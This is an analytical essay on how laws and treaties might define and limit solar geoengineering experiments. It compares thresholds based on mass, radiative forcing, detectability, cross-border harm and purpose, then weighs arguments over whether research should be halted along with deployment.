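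The average is the local forcing multiplied by the fraction of the Earth's surface affected and by the fraction of the year it lasts. If a ship brightened clouds by 50 watts per square metre over 100 square kilometres for ten days, the average would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷ watts per square metre, so the test could go ahead. For sulphur dioxide, the scaling above puts the lower threshold at about 10 tonnes a year and the upper one at about 100,000 tonnes. Keith's example of a small test, quoted in Scientific American's *Would-Be Geoengineers Call for Research Guidelines*, was a release of one tonne of water vapour, less than a transatlantic flight produces.

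The upper threshold is 10,000 times the lower one, and Parson and Keith chose not to propose rules for anything in between. They thought the extremes needed action most urgently, and that expanding experiments into the middle range would add little scientific value. Researchers have since found reasons to experiment in that range. Reflective proposes releasing 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in one hemisphere over a single season, to follow the particles for months as they grow, spread and fall out. By the scaling above, that would cause a forcing of about 0.0026 watts per square metre, a quarter of the moratorium level, so Parson and Keith's scheme would neither forbid nor authorise it.

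A global average also hides strong local effects. The atmospheric scientists Wood and Ackerman note that each ship track adds tens of watts per square metre to the sunlight reflected beneath it, although all ship tracks together have a negligible effect on the climate. An operator could brighten the clouds by 50 watts per square metre year-round over an area about the size of Iceland and stay just under the moratorium threshold. Fishermen and coastal farmers might see that as deployment. Forcing also doesn't measure harm unrelated to sunlight, such as damage to ozone.

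A forcing of a millionth of a watt per square metre is too small to measure, so the operator has to calculate it. The result depends on assumptions about the size of the particles and how long they stay aloft, and an operator near the limit could choose favourable ones. The rule could prevent this by fixing how much forcing each tonne counts for, though the calculation would be less accurate.

In *Geoengineering* (2013), Clive Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, rejected the whole approach, arguing that the main risks of research are political and "cannot be measured in Wm-²". Several projects could each stay below the lower threshold and together create a constituency that makes the technology hard to stop. Adding up the year's forcing would account for the projects' combined physical effect, but not for this political risk. A hundred one-tonne releases would still cause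 almost no forcing, even if they had established a new industry. For anyone who shares Hamilton's concern, a forcing threshold sensibly limits environmental risk but does not prevent lock-in.

### Whether a test can show the climate's response

Another approach is to draw the line where an intervention's effect becomes detectable. Parson and Keith chose their upper threshold partly on this basis, describing it as a level at which the global climate response is barely detectable. According to Scientific American, it is also about where instruments begin to detect a change in the sunlight the planet absorbs. A change in temperature or rainfall is much harder to detect, and scientists have disagreed about whether any test short of deployment could show one.

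In January 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued in *Science* that nobody could test stratospheric aerosol injection without full-scale implementation. One reason was particle growth. Aircraft could test nozzles and measure a plume in clean air for the first minutes or hours. But in a working programme, the gas would enter air that already held a cloud of particles and would make many of them larger, and that growth determines how much material the programme needs. Only injection into an existing cloud would show this growth, and winds would spread such a cloud far beyond any test area.

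Their other reason was natural variation in the climate. Robock's group cited simulations in which injecting 5 megatonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, equivalent to a Pinatubo every four years, lowered the global temperature but also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect the food and water of more than 2 billion people. With much less sulphur, natural variation would hide any effect on the monsoon. As further evidence, the group noted that Asian monsoon rain fell sharply the summer after Pinatubo, while the smaller eruptions of Kasatochi and Sarychev had no measurable effect. It estimated that Pinatubo released 20 megatonnes and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C, both higher than the Royal Society's figures. A useful test would therefore need a large forcing for about a decade, and the group saw no real difference between that and deployment. Such a test would also be hard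 to stop, because of termination shock and because the new industry would lobby to continue.

MacMynowski and colleagues replied to the argument about natural variation. They proposed varying the forcing deliberately, for example by switching it on and off every couple of years, and looking for climate changes that follow the same rhythm. Greenhouse warming doesn't follow that rhythm, so the test's effect is easier to detect than the effect of a constant forcing. They ran twelve 500-year simulations in a British climate model, varying the strength of the sun in cycles of 2 to 64 years, and compared the response with the model's natural variability.

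They summarised the comparison in a signal-to-noise ratio, *s*. This is the climate's response to a forcing of 1 watt per square metre, divided by the natural variation in a year of testing. After *N* years at a forcing of *u* watts per square metre, the uncertainty in the measured response, as a fraction of the response itself, is

1 / (*s* × *u* × √*N*)

So halving the forcing quadruples the time needed for the same accuracy. The table gives their ratios for a four-year cycle and the years of testing the formula implies at 1 watt per square metre.

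| What the test measures | Signal-to-noise ratio | Years for ±50% accuracy | Years for ±25% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature over India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall over India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

At this forcing, detecting even a change in local temperature with 95% confidence would take longer still, more than 50 years over most of the planet. But a test can be useful without being accurate. MacMynowski and colleagues considered a decade at 0.4 watts per square metre, about a tenth of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They calculated that scientists could then be 90% confident that the response to a forcing as large as that doubling was no more than 1.5°C above their estimate.

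They acknowledge that their method has limits. A short cycle reveals the fast responses of the atmosphere and the upper ocean, but not slow changes such as shifts in ocean circulation. Scientists would have to multiply the measured temperature response by about 3.5 to estimate the long-term one, and only models can supply that factor. A short test could also make solar geoengineering look far worse for the monsoon than lasting use would be, because land cools faster than the sea. In a two-year cycle, the change in Indian rain for each degree of global cooling was up to seven times its long-term value.

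The simulations dimmed the sun instead of injecting particles, so they don't address Robock's point about particle growth. Reflective's proposed 25,000-tonne experiment would partly address it by showing how particles develop over months. But it would use less than a third of one percent of the sulphur needed each year for a degree of cooling, so the cloud would be much thinner than in a working programme.

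Even where MacMynowski and colleagues are right, the tests they describe are very large. By the scaling above, 0.4 watts per square metre would take about 4 megatonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, and 1 watt about 10 megatonnes. They accept that "sub-scale deployment" accurately describes such a test, and say it would be premature to begin one. They also suggest adding the test signal to a gradual start of real deployment, so that the same flights would serve both purposes. A decade-long test at 4 megatonnes a year would match the UNEP panel's marker on mass and fall short of it only in duration, by ten years. Any exemption for research into the climate's response would therefore also allow deployment.

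A rule based on a detectable change in temperature would instead catch too little. By the formula above, if an operator switched a megatonne a year on and off, it would take around 400 years to detect the effect on global temperature with 95% confidence. An operator who increased the dose slowly would be even harder to catch, because the cooling would resemble other slow changes in the climate. A rule based on detecting the particles would be stricter. Reflective chose 25,000 tonnes partly so that the sulphate would stand out from the natural background for the length of the experiment. But detecting the particles requires satellites in the right orbits, and states that wanted a weak rule could choose not to pay for them.

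After this exchange, Robock, MacMartin and colleagues (2013) examined what scientists could learn without a deliberate release, from volcanic eruptions and ship tracks, in *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs*. Volcanoes are an imperfect substitute because, as MacMynowski and colleagues explained, a brief pulse changes rainfall more, relative to temperature, than a permanent layer would.

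### Harm across borders

The European Commission's scientific advisers would judge an experiment by its risk of significant harm across borders. This test comes closest to what other countries care about. It could rule out a small release of a toxic material near a border, which the Parliamentary Office's mass ranges and Parson and Keith's forcing thresholds would allow. It does not cover harm that stays inside one country.

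Harm from an experiment is hard to prove. Before the experiment, a regulator has to rely on models, which are least reliable for local effects. Robock and his colleagues warned that nobody could rule out local damage in advance of a ten-year test, and that even a major disruption of farming would be hard to blame on the test afterwards. The detection times above support them. A country that lost its harvest in the eighth year of someone else's test would wait decades for statistical evidence. MacMynowski and colleagues draw the more reassuring conclusion from the same numbers that the local changes caused by a modest test would probably be too small to detect. Both conclusions can be true, in which case a legal test of harm would rarely be met.

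A remote test site is a poor safeguard. Robock's group found in simulations that sulphur injected near the North Pole would cool the atmosphere as far south as 30°N, the latitude of Cairo, and weaken the African and Asian summer monsoons, although some scientists have argued that a test there would affect only the Arctic. An operator could also look for a sympathetic assessor, or a host state that sets a high bar for what counts as "significant". The "significance" threshold would work better if the operator bore the burden of proof and an international panel made the assessment.

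### Purpose

All the tests so far have trouble distinguishing solar geoengineering from ordinary pollution. Ten tonnes of sulphur dioxide is less than 2% of what the world's aircraft emit in a day, according to Reflective, so a limit on mass or forcing that ignored purpose would ground the airlines. Intent distinguishes solar geoengineering from aviation and shipping, and it could also distinguish research from use.

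*Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009), a report by Jason Blackstock and nine other scientists for the research group Novim, separates field experiments from deployment by size and purpose. An experiment is limited in duration, magnitude or area, and its primary goal is to find out whether a method works rather than to counteract warming. But the report allows cooling as a secondary consideration in the design, so a government could run a programme that cooled its region, publish the data and call it an experiment. The limit on size would have to rule this out, and the report gives no number for it. It does warn that an experiment at regional scale or above would inevitably carry some risk to the climate, and that larger experiments do not necessarily yield proportionately more knowledge.

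Classifying experiments by declared intent can also produce strange results. By that standard, SRM360 notes, the first outdoor solar geoengineering experiments took place in Russia between 2008 and 2010. Yuri Izrael's team released particles in the lower atmosphere and said they were studying stratospheric injection, though their work bore little resemblance to it. An American experiment in 2011, the Eastern Pacific Emitted Aerosol Cloud Experiment, would not count because its motive was to understand how particles affect clouds, even though it provided useful insights into marine cloud brightening. For its own tracker of experiments, SRM360 considers whether the work was intended to advance research or deployment, and whether the method could cool the planet by at least 1°C.

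Parson and Keith object that purpose-based rules encourage people to hide their purpose. A scientist who would need a licence for a geoengineering experiment could describe the same flight as cloud physics and need none. People with a commercial motive can do this too. In 2012 a project off British Columbia spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres of ocean to feed plankton. Ocean fertilisation aims to remove carbon dioxide rather than reflect sunlight, but it raises the same problem. The organisers said they wanted to restore salmon stocks and earn carbon credits, so a ban on fertilisation to cool the climate might have missed their project.

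A law could therefore use purpose to decide what it covers, applying only to releases made to reflect sunlight or to study how to do so. This would exclude airlines. But an operator covered by the law should not be able to escape a limit on size by claiming to be doing research.

### The same releases under each threshold

The next table compares a single year's release with the main thresholds. The last two columns are estimates from the calculations above, since neither test has an official number.

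| Release of sulphur dioxide | Parliamentary Office's ranges | Parson and Keith | UNEP panel's marker | Detectable in global temperature | Significant harm across borders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kilogram | Small | Research may proceed | Far below | No | No |
| 1 tonne | Small, at the upper limit | Research may proceed | Far below | No | No |
| 1,000 tonnes | Intermediate, at the upper limit | No rule | Far below | No | Very unlikely |
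| 1 megatonne | Above every range | Moratorium | Below | No | Possible, but hard to prove |

The criteria give the same answer for releases of kilograms or tonnes, but not for a megatonne. Parson and Keith would forbid a release of that size, even though repeating it for twenty years would not reach the UNEP panel's marker. Their limit is the better one for a moratorium because it would apply long before a sudden halt became dangerous. However, it would rule out every experiment able to measure the climate's response, since the smallest that MacMynowski and colleagues considered useful is 40 times the limit.

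Two classifications published in 2026 are aimed at the middle range. Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, reject a simple division into small and large. They describe 14 plausible experiments: six with stratospheric aerosols, five with marine clouds and three that would thin high or mixed-phase clouds. They then sort them into three phases:

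- Near-phase experiments are feasible now, both technically and under existing rules.
- Intermediate-phase experiments are technically feasible but would probably cross a regulatory threshold.
- Distant-phase experiments are plausible, but would need a comprehensive review and new forms of governance.

They find that many plausible experiments belong to a grey zone, where the scientific value is high and the rules are underdeveloped. This contradicts Parson and Keith's expectation that scientists would have little reason to work in the middle. But a drafter cannot copy the boundaries from this scheme, because the phases depend partly on existing law. The same experiment could be near-phase in one country and intermediate-phase in another, and a new law would move the boundaries. The scheme is useful for identifying experiments that existing law does not handle well.

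Sarah Doherty and three colleagues (2026) classify marine cloud brightening studies by area. According to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026), their framework begins with tests of small-scale cloud processes and localised tests over about 10 to 100 square kilometres, moves to regional trials over 1,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, and ends with larger perturbations. Researchers would have to meet measurable thresholds before moving up a stage. Ana Barros, an editor of the journal that published the framework, says it includes monitoring for harm such as regional changes in temperature or rainfall.

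The steps are a sensible guide for scientists, because a test whose effect cannot be detected wastes money. But area alone would be a weak legal boundary. The largest regional trial would cover roughly the area of Iceland, and whether it crossed Parson and Keith's upper threshold would depend on how strongly and for how long it brightened the clouds. At 50 watts per square metre, a ten-day trial would fall far below the threshold, while a year-round trial would almost reach it.

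A workable rule would combine the tests. A release's purpose would determine whether the rule applied. The rule would then forbid the release if the year's total forcing, calculated at a fixed rate per tonne and added up across all operators, exceeded a ceiling. A separate test of harm would catch small but dangerous releases. The choice of ceiling would still matter for experiments such as Reflective's 25,000-tonne release, which a limit of 1,000 tonnes a year would forbid and a limit of 0.01 watts per square metre would leave to whoever issues the permits.

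## Whether research should be stopped too

A ceiling on releases leaves modelling, laboratory work and small outdoor experiments legal. Supporters of a non-use agreement want to stop the technology earlier, mainly because they believe research makes deployment more likely and weakens efforts to cut emissions. Supporters of research answer that governments cannot decide sensibly without it, and that a halt would also do harm. Both groups claim to be applying the precautionary principle.

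### Whether research leads to deployment

Critics often describe research as a slippery slope. SAPEA explains the worry that research could create its own momentum, or lock in a particular design, and so prejudge later decisions about deployment. In *Sleepwalking into Lock-in?* (2019), the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon argued that future people could inherit a programme they never chose and could not safely end, and that the rules for research should protect them from that. In *The Dangers of Mainstreaming Solar Geoengineering* (2023), Jennie Stephens and colleagues made a more political argument against the research programme proposed by the US National Academies, which they feared would make the technology look like an ordinary part of climate policy.

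To justify stopping research, the argument needs five claims:

1. Research creates people and organisations with an interest in continuing it.
2. Their work makes deployment look like a normal policy option.
3. Governments then deploy in circumstances where they would otherwise have refused.
4. Deployment in those circumstances does more harm than good.
5. Weaker rules, such as conditions on funding or a fresh decision at each stage, would not prevent this.

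The argument depends on all five claims, so someone who thought each was 80% likely, independently of the others, should give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance of being right.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about interests. Most of the field's money is recent. A study by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign found that private funders directed over a quarter of their payments to groups that raise awareness of solar geoengineering or advocate it, while public money went almost entirely to research. In Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, a former supporter of research recalls that the idea reached the mainstream in 2009 as a provocation in a popular economics book. Within a few years it had research funding and several proposals for international rules, and it now has start-ups and its own advocacy groups.

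It is less clear whether research makes deployment look normal. Biermann and colleagues were already objecting to an "increasing normalization" of the idea in 2022, and that normalization has continued since. In September 2026 a leading scientist argued that solar geoengineering should be treated as a serious option for cooling the planet, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), from the publisher Frontiers. But African and EU governments became more opposed to deployment while research funding was growing, and Britain has funded research without moving towards deployment.

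The record of outdoor experiments also suggests that research has so far built little momentum towards deployment. SAPEA reports that most planned experiments have met opposition, and that either the researchers postponed or cancelled them or public authorities refused permission. The campaign can answer that the experiments stopped because people fought them. In *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, for instance, it describes Indigenous resistance organised around the Saami Council as central to the end of SCoPEx. So although the record is good evidence that research need not lead to deployment, it is a poor guide to what would happen if the opposition weakened.

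Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering, so there is no direct evidence that research would lead governments to deploy it. Decades of indoor research have not led to deployment, though the field had very little money for most of that time. Silvia Ribeiro of the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, predicts in EnviroNews Nigeria's *Civil society groups decry recommendations to EU on Solar Radiation Modification* (2024) that whoever controls the technology will use it unilaterally, as she says has happened with other dangerous technologies. However, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which shows that governments can give up an activity they have mastered, though they had already carried out hundreds of tests.

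Lock-in is also stronger after deployment than before it. After decades of deployment, the risk of termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow a sudden stop, would give every government a strong reason to continue. A funding agency that closes a research programme faces objections from grantees but does not change the climate. McKinnon's worry about people who cannot safely stop therefore applies to research only if research leads to deployment.

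Whether deployment would do more harm than good depends partly on whether anyone could control it fairly, which the campaign denies. Even people who share that view disagree about whether weaker rules would be enough. Daniel Callies, another philosopher, concludes in *The Slippery Slope Argument against Geoengineering Research* (2019) that the argument does not justify giving up research. In Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?*, one signatory of the non-use letter prefers a moratorium to a permanent ban. He thinks governments could design rules like those for ocean fertilisation, which restrict commercial projects but exempt legitimate scientific research. He adds that the results of well-governed research might change his mind about the restriction.

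The slippery-slope argument therefore supports some restrictions better than others. It is fairly strong against investors who need deployment to make a profit and against paying for advocacy out of a research budget, but weak against a university group that models the monsoon on a public grant. Yet the non-use agreement's funding clause would affect the university group sooner than the investors.

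### Whether research weakens emissions cuts

Mitigation deterrence could work through the public, or through governments and industry. Researchers have mostly studied the public. They tell some people about solar geoengineering, then compare what those people do about emissions with the actions of people who were not told.

*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), by Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz, reports an experiment in Germany with more than 650 people. It measured how much participants actually paid to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about stratospheric aerosol injection offset more than those who had not, and seemed to see the technology as a potential threat.

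Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo (2024) used a larger, representative sample of 2,284 Americans in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about climate change in general and a third about a different topic. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the study to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. They also said whether they supported a carbon tax and whether they intended to cut their own emissions. Reading about solar geoengineering made no significant difference. A study can be too small to detect an effect, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested whether the data were compatible with an effect large enough to matter, and concluded that they were not.

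In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, by Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022), groups of players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the citizens, decided how much to contribute to cutting emissions. The citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected geoengineering to deter these contributions, so they avoided it even though everyone would have done better with it.

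These experiments are good evidence that hearing about solar geoengineering does not make people care less about emissions, but much weaker evidence about governments. Reading a short text in a survey is very different from hearing a government say, year after year, that it has a cheap way to cool the planet. None of the three tested whether funding research changes a state's emissions policy.

The more worrying route is official planning. SAPEA warns that solar geoengineering could displace emissions cuts in the models that economists use to compare climate policies, or could justify larger "residual" emissions, which a country does not plan to eliminate. These models typically calculate the cheapest way to meet a target, so if a modeller sets a temperature target and allows cheap cooling, the result will include fewer emissions cuts. A finance ministry could then cite that result even though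 no one had lied. The signatory on Legal Planet says that something similar happened with carbon removal, where exaggerated promises and misleading modelling helped commercial interests to resist the phase-out of fossil fuels.

Nobody has measured how large this effect would be for solar geoengineering, and it would be hard to rule out other causes. Governments have often delayed climate action for reasons unrelated to solar geoengineering. The UN climate conference in Antalya, for example, ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision, and the draft did not mention fossil fuels.

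If the prospect of geoengineering does deter emissions cuts, a halt on research might do little to prevent it. The idea is already public, and a politician could use it as an excuse whether or not scientists were still working on it. Research that documents side effects might even make the excuse less convincing, and there is a hint of this in the German experiment. On the other hand, a government with a large research programme could cite it as proof that it was doing something about climate change. The European advisers propose keeping the research budget separate from money for emissions cuts, which would stop one from replacing the other but would not stop a minister from making the excuse.

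### What research can and cannot settle

The non-use campaign's reply to UNEP, *Precaution Means Non-Use*, argues that better knowledge would not help much. UNEP's working paper lists termination shock, geopolitical instability, uneven regional effects and dependence lasting generations, but then recommends more modelling and field research, a step the campaign calls a non sequitur. The campaign points out that, by UNEP's own account, the models assume globally coordinated governance and stable deployment, and field experiments are too limited to show how the whole climate would respond. It argues that the decisive risks concern who would control the planet's temperature, on whose behalf, and what people could do if they were harmed, and that better simulations of how particles grow would not answer these questions.

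The political questions depend partly on physical ones. India's reasons for opposing a programme would depend on what it did to the monsoon, and the danger of conflict would be smaller if the regional effects were slight. The physics is still unsettled enough to affect these questions. Reflective has compiled a database of gaps in the science of stratospheric aerosol injection, including a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. Reflective's head, Dakota Gruener, discussed the database with Roberts (2026) in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*.

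SAPEA notes that research may also make people more reluctant to use solar geoengineering, or rule out some methods as infeasible or unwanted. Its review cites modelling which suggests that whitening the Earth's surface is unlikely to counteract warming on a large scale. It also reports that every study of space mirrors so far has concluded that the technology is far from available and would be very expensive. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, a study of the leading method, found that there may be less room for a "low-risk" design than the literature reflects, particularly with solid particles.

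These findings only partly support the advocates of research, because scientists reached them without releasing anything outdoors, and a non-use agreement would still allow much of this kind of work. The engineering study might be an exception, since a strict funding agency might class its analysis of supply chains and injection equipment as development and refuse to fund it, even though its conclusion discourages use.

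Decision-makers may also ignore what researchers find. At Queen Mary University of London, scientists, military officers, former officials and specialists in international relations played out negotiations set in the present, in 2027 and in 2028. They represented the American and Chinese governments, technology companies, Indigenous groups and others. CHIP's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), a Polish account of a report in Wired, says that the players often did not respond to expert data on the effects of geoengineering and followed national interests instead. They never reached an agreement. One role-playing exercise proves little, and its organisers say it is not a prophecy, but its outcome is what the campaign would expect.

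Supporters of research also object to how people summarise the evidence. Kwesi Quagraine, a climate scientist at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, told SRM360 that UNEP's subtitle confuses the claim that the evidence is insufficient to justify deployment with the claim that it rules the technology out. He says the major assessments support only the first claim. Janos Pasztor, who used to run an initiative on governing these technologies, added that viability is a policy judgement and not purely a scientific one. The campaign could agree with Pasztor, because if viability is a matter of policy, governments can decide against solar geoengineering now, without waiting for more science.

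A simple formula shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that deployment would do good, by an amount *G*, and that otherwise it would do harm, by an amount *H*. Without research it refuses, because the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit. Perfect research would let it deploy only in the good case, which is worth *pG* on average. But suppose that research also creates momentum, so that with probability *m* the government deploys whatever the findings are. The average value of doing the research then falls to

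*pG* − *m*(1 − *p*)*H*

and the research is worth doing only if

*m* < *pG* / ((1 − *p*)*H*)

The next table gives the highest tolerable chance of momentum for some invented values.

| Chance that deployment would do good | If harm would equal benefit | If harm would be five times the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 40% | 67% | 13% |

Someone who thinks that deployment has a fair chance of doing good, and that its harms would be limited, can accept a high risk that research will lead to deployment, while someone who expects severe harm can accept almost none. The campaign goes further. In its view, the outcome depends on politics, about which research reveals nothing, so research has no value that could justify even a small chance of creating momentum towards deployment. The formula overstates the case for research by assuming that it gives a certain answer,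 but understates it by leaving out the possibility that somebody else deploys anyway.

### What a halt would cost

Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) argue that rejecting public research in advance would deprive future policymakers of knowledge and capability. Claudia Wieners and colleagues (2023) made a similar case for balanced research in *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it*. They worry that a government might one day face severe warming and strong pressure to deploy, with little idea of what would happen. In the example above, deployment has a 20% chance of doing good, and harm would equal benefit. If there were also a 10% chance of such an uninformed deployment, and research would prevent it, the tolerable chance of momentum would rise from 25% to about 33%.

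How likely somebody else is to deploy therefore matters a great deal. Supporters of research often mention a rogue state or billionaire. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Harvard's Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) gives the fullest argument for that view. It considers a programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century, which would need roughly a hundred to several hundred specialised aircraft. Only ten states have an aerospace industry that could build them: the United States, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. The manufacturers depend so heavily on their governments that none is likely to build such a fleet against its government's wishes.

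The operator would also need airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, and enough power to resist everyone who objected. Horton and his co-authors conclude that only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition, and they leave open whether either could stop the other. Keith has long argued for research, so he has no obvious reason to play down a threat that other supporters of research often cite.

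The conclusion covers a global, fast and continuous programme, which they do not regard as sensible themselves, but not every kind of deployment. A smaller state might begin slowly or aim only at the poles, although Wake Smith, one of the three, has said that only the largest economies could afford even a polar scheme, according to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024). In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner consider the possibility that non-state actors such as environmental groups could release material from large numbers of small balloons. Nobody has shown that this would work on a scale that matters, and Make Sunsets' releases are far too small to test it.

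If Horton and his colleagues are right, the fear of rogue actors is a weak reason to keep research going. But a treaty without the United States and China would bind only countries that could not deploy against serious opposition anyway. The other eight states would still need research so that they had scientists who could judge an American or Chinese programme. Horton and his colleagues also recommend dialogue between the two powers, partly through scientific collaboration, which a broad halt on research would rule out.

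Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept a halt soon. *Planetary Power* (Lazard 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies and research to gain a strategic edge. In the London exercise, as CHIP describes it, the players representing the two countries rejected rules that might restrict their own research or help the other side. Reports of suspicious research flights turned the talks into mutual accusations, and delegations left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes, though not all the suspicions were well founded. Open, published research would leave rivals less to guess about, but research flights also caused the suspicion. A ban on outdoor experiments would make any such flight a clear violation, if somebody could detect it.

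A halt would also affect scientists in poorer countries, where funding for the field is only starting. *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* reports that Reflective awarded $400,000 across eight research grants that year, and that 30% of the recipients were in the global South. The grants averaged $50,000, much less than the funding for the British programmes. Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian researcher, told SRM360 that without research and open discussion, vulnerable regions such as Africa might have to make decisions without adequate knowledge, representation or preparation. Quagraine fears that if people conclude that science has ruled the technology out, African research will lose its case for funding while the debate continues in the North.

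The campaign replies that sharing research capacity does not mean sharing the power to decide whether anyone develops the technology. African governments seem to share that view, since they have called for non-use three times since 2023. Their calls and the researchers' wishes are more compatible than they look, because a non-use agreement would still let a team in Accra model West African rain with public money. The danger for African scientists is that foreign funders, who pay for most of the work, would treat a narrow halt as a reason to stop funding the field altogether.

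Finally, a halt could move research to places where the public sees less of it. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, from Geoengineering Monitor, a group critical of the technology, lists about €127 million of funding for 2025. About €76 million came from the British state and the Swiss National Science Foundation, and €50 million went to the company Stardust. Without the public money, almost all the listed funding would have gone to Stardust. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* argues that responsible governance depends on publicly funded research designed to answer policymakers' questions, and that a moratorium on deployment should not extend to research.

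Opponents of research can answer that a company like Stardust, which works with university researchers, also depends on public science, and that refusing patents would make it less valuable to investors. No major funder has stopped yet, so nobody can check which effect would be stronger. The only precedent is a small one, in which Make Sunsets launched balloons in Nevada instead after Mexico announced its ban.

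### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that governments should guard against serious or irreversible harm even when the science is uncertain. The European advisers use it to justify a moratorium on deployment while they ask for more research. UNEP's working paper says that precaution requires careful oversight and does not mean inaction. The non-use campaign holds that the principle requires governments to stop development now.

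The campaign's lawyers describe the principle as a procedure. Scientists assess the possible effects, their probability and the uncertainty. Governments then weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, aiming to reduce risk to an acceptable level. If serious and unacceptable risks remain, governments may prohibit the activity without full scientific proof. The campaign does not accept that the dangers of warming can justify the dangers of solar geoengineering. It sees warming as a reason to cut emissions rather than to intervene in the climate a second time.

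The campaign also relies on recent opinions from international courts. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked the duty to protect the marine environment closely to the precautionary approach, and in July 2025 the International Court of Justice confirmed that approach as a guide to the applicable law. According to the campaign, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went furthest by reversing the burden of proof in environmental matters, so that those who want to develop solar geoengineering would have to show that it is safe and governable.

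Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam who led the campaign's reply, has since turned the argument into an article in the journal *Earth System Governance* with an international group of co-authors. The university's summary, *Precaution means non-use: international law points away from solar geoengineering* (2026), explains the central step. Precaution ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. Nobody could safely obtain that evidence for solar geoengineering, because any programme large enough to supply it would impose the risks in question. The restraint therefore does not end, and she and her co-authors conclude that there should be no development, outdoor experiments or deployment.

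The article also responds to the strongest practical argument for the technology, that the world may need it to limit the damage when warming passes 1.5°C. It argues that under the terms governments have adopted, a large overshoot is a failure to meet the goal. Masking the overshoot would leave its cause in place, do nothing about ocean acidity, and make it easier to keep emitting.

The step about evidence is largely sound for deployment. It matches climate scientists' finding that natural variation would hide the regional effects of any test much smaller than deployment. But it does not by itself justify banning a one-tonne release, let alone a laboratory study, since neither imposes the risks of a planetary programme. Banning those requires a further reason to think that small-scale research leads to the dangerous kind, which is the slippery-slope argument again. A government that finds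 the evidence for the slope unconvincing can accept everything the courts have said about precaution and still allow a small experiment.

Other lawyers find more latitude in the precautionary principle. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search for Climate Safety* (2025), an article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, concludes that the principle leaves "wide – but not unbounded – discretion" and can usefully frame reasoned public debate. It also argues that recent expert reports on solar geoengineering applied precaution incorrectly. Its authors received funding from the EU's project on responsible research and from the Centre for Future Generations, which supports research, and several of the Amsterdam article's authors belong to the non-use campaign. Neither affiliation makes the legal reasoning wrong. But both sides could sign a treaty clause that says only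 "in accordance with the precautionary principle", because the phrase does not settle whether a ban covers research or only deployment.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Several of the disagreements are factual, and evidence could narrow them. Scientists can learn more about how particles grow, and perhaps about how far rainfall would shift. Social scientists could study whether countries that fund solar geoengineering research later weaken their emissions targets, which would be far more informative than another survey of individuals. If one large funder stopped, others could see whether private money replaced its funding.

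Whether the world could ever govern deployment fairly is also a factual question, but research can't settle it beforehand because the answer depends on institutions that do not exist. The London exercise and the failures of climate diplomacy are reasons for pessimism, but they don't establish that no arrangement could work fifty years from now. Legal Planet reports that even the governance experts who signed the non-use letter disagree about this.

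Other disagreements concern values, and would remain even if everyone agreed about the physics and the politics. People differ over how much extra risk of a harmful deployment to accept for a better-informed decision, and over whether the burden of proof should fall on those who want to run an experiment or those who want to stop it. The campaign also holds that communities exposed to an experiment must be able to refuse it, while most proposals for governed research offer them consultation. SAPEA adds that the two sides differ over what counts as valid knowledge about the future, which may explain why the same model results reassure one side and alarm the other.

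## Writing a ban that reaches research

A government that wants to stop research as well as deployment has to say which research it means. The non-use agreement specifies this only with one undefined word, "development". Mexico and several American states have used blunter wording, and the results suggest what a drafter should copy and what to avoid.

### Defining development

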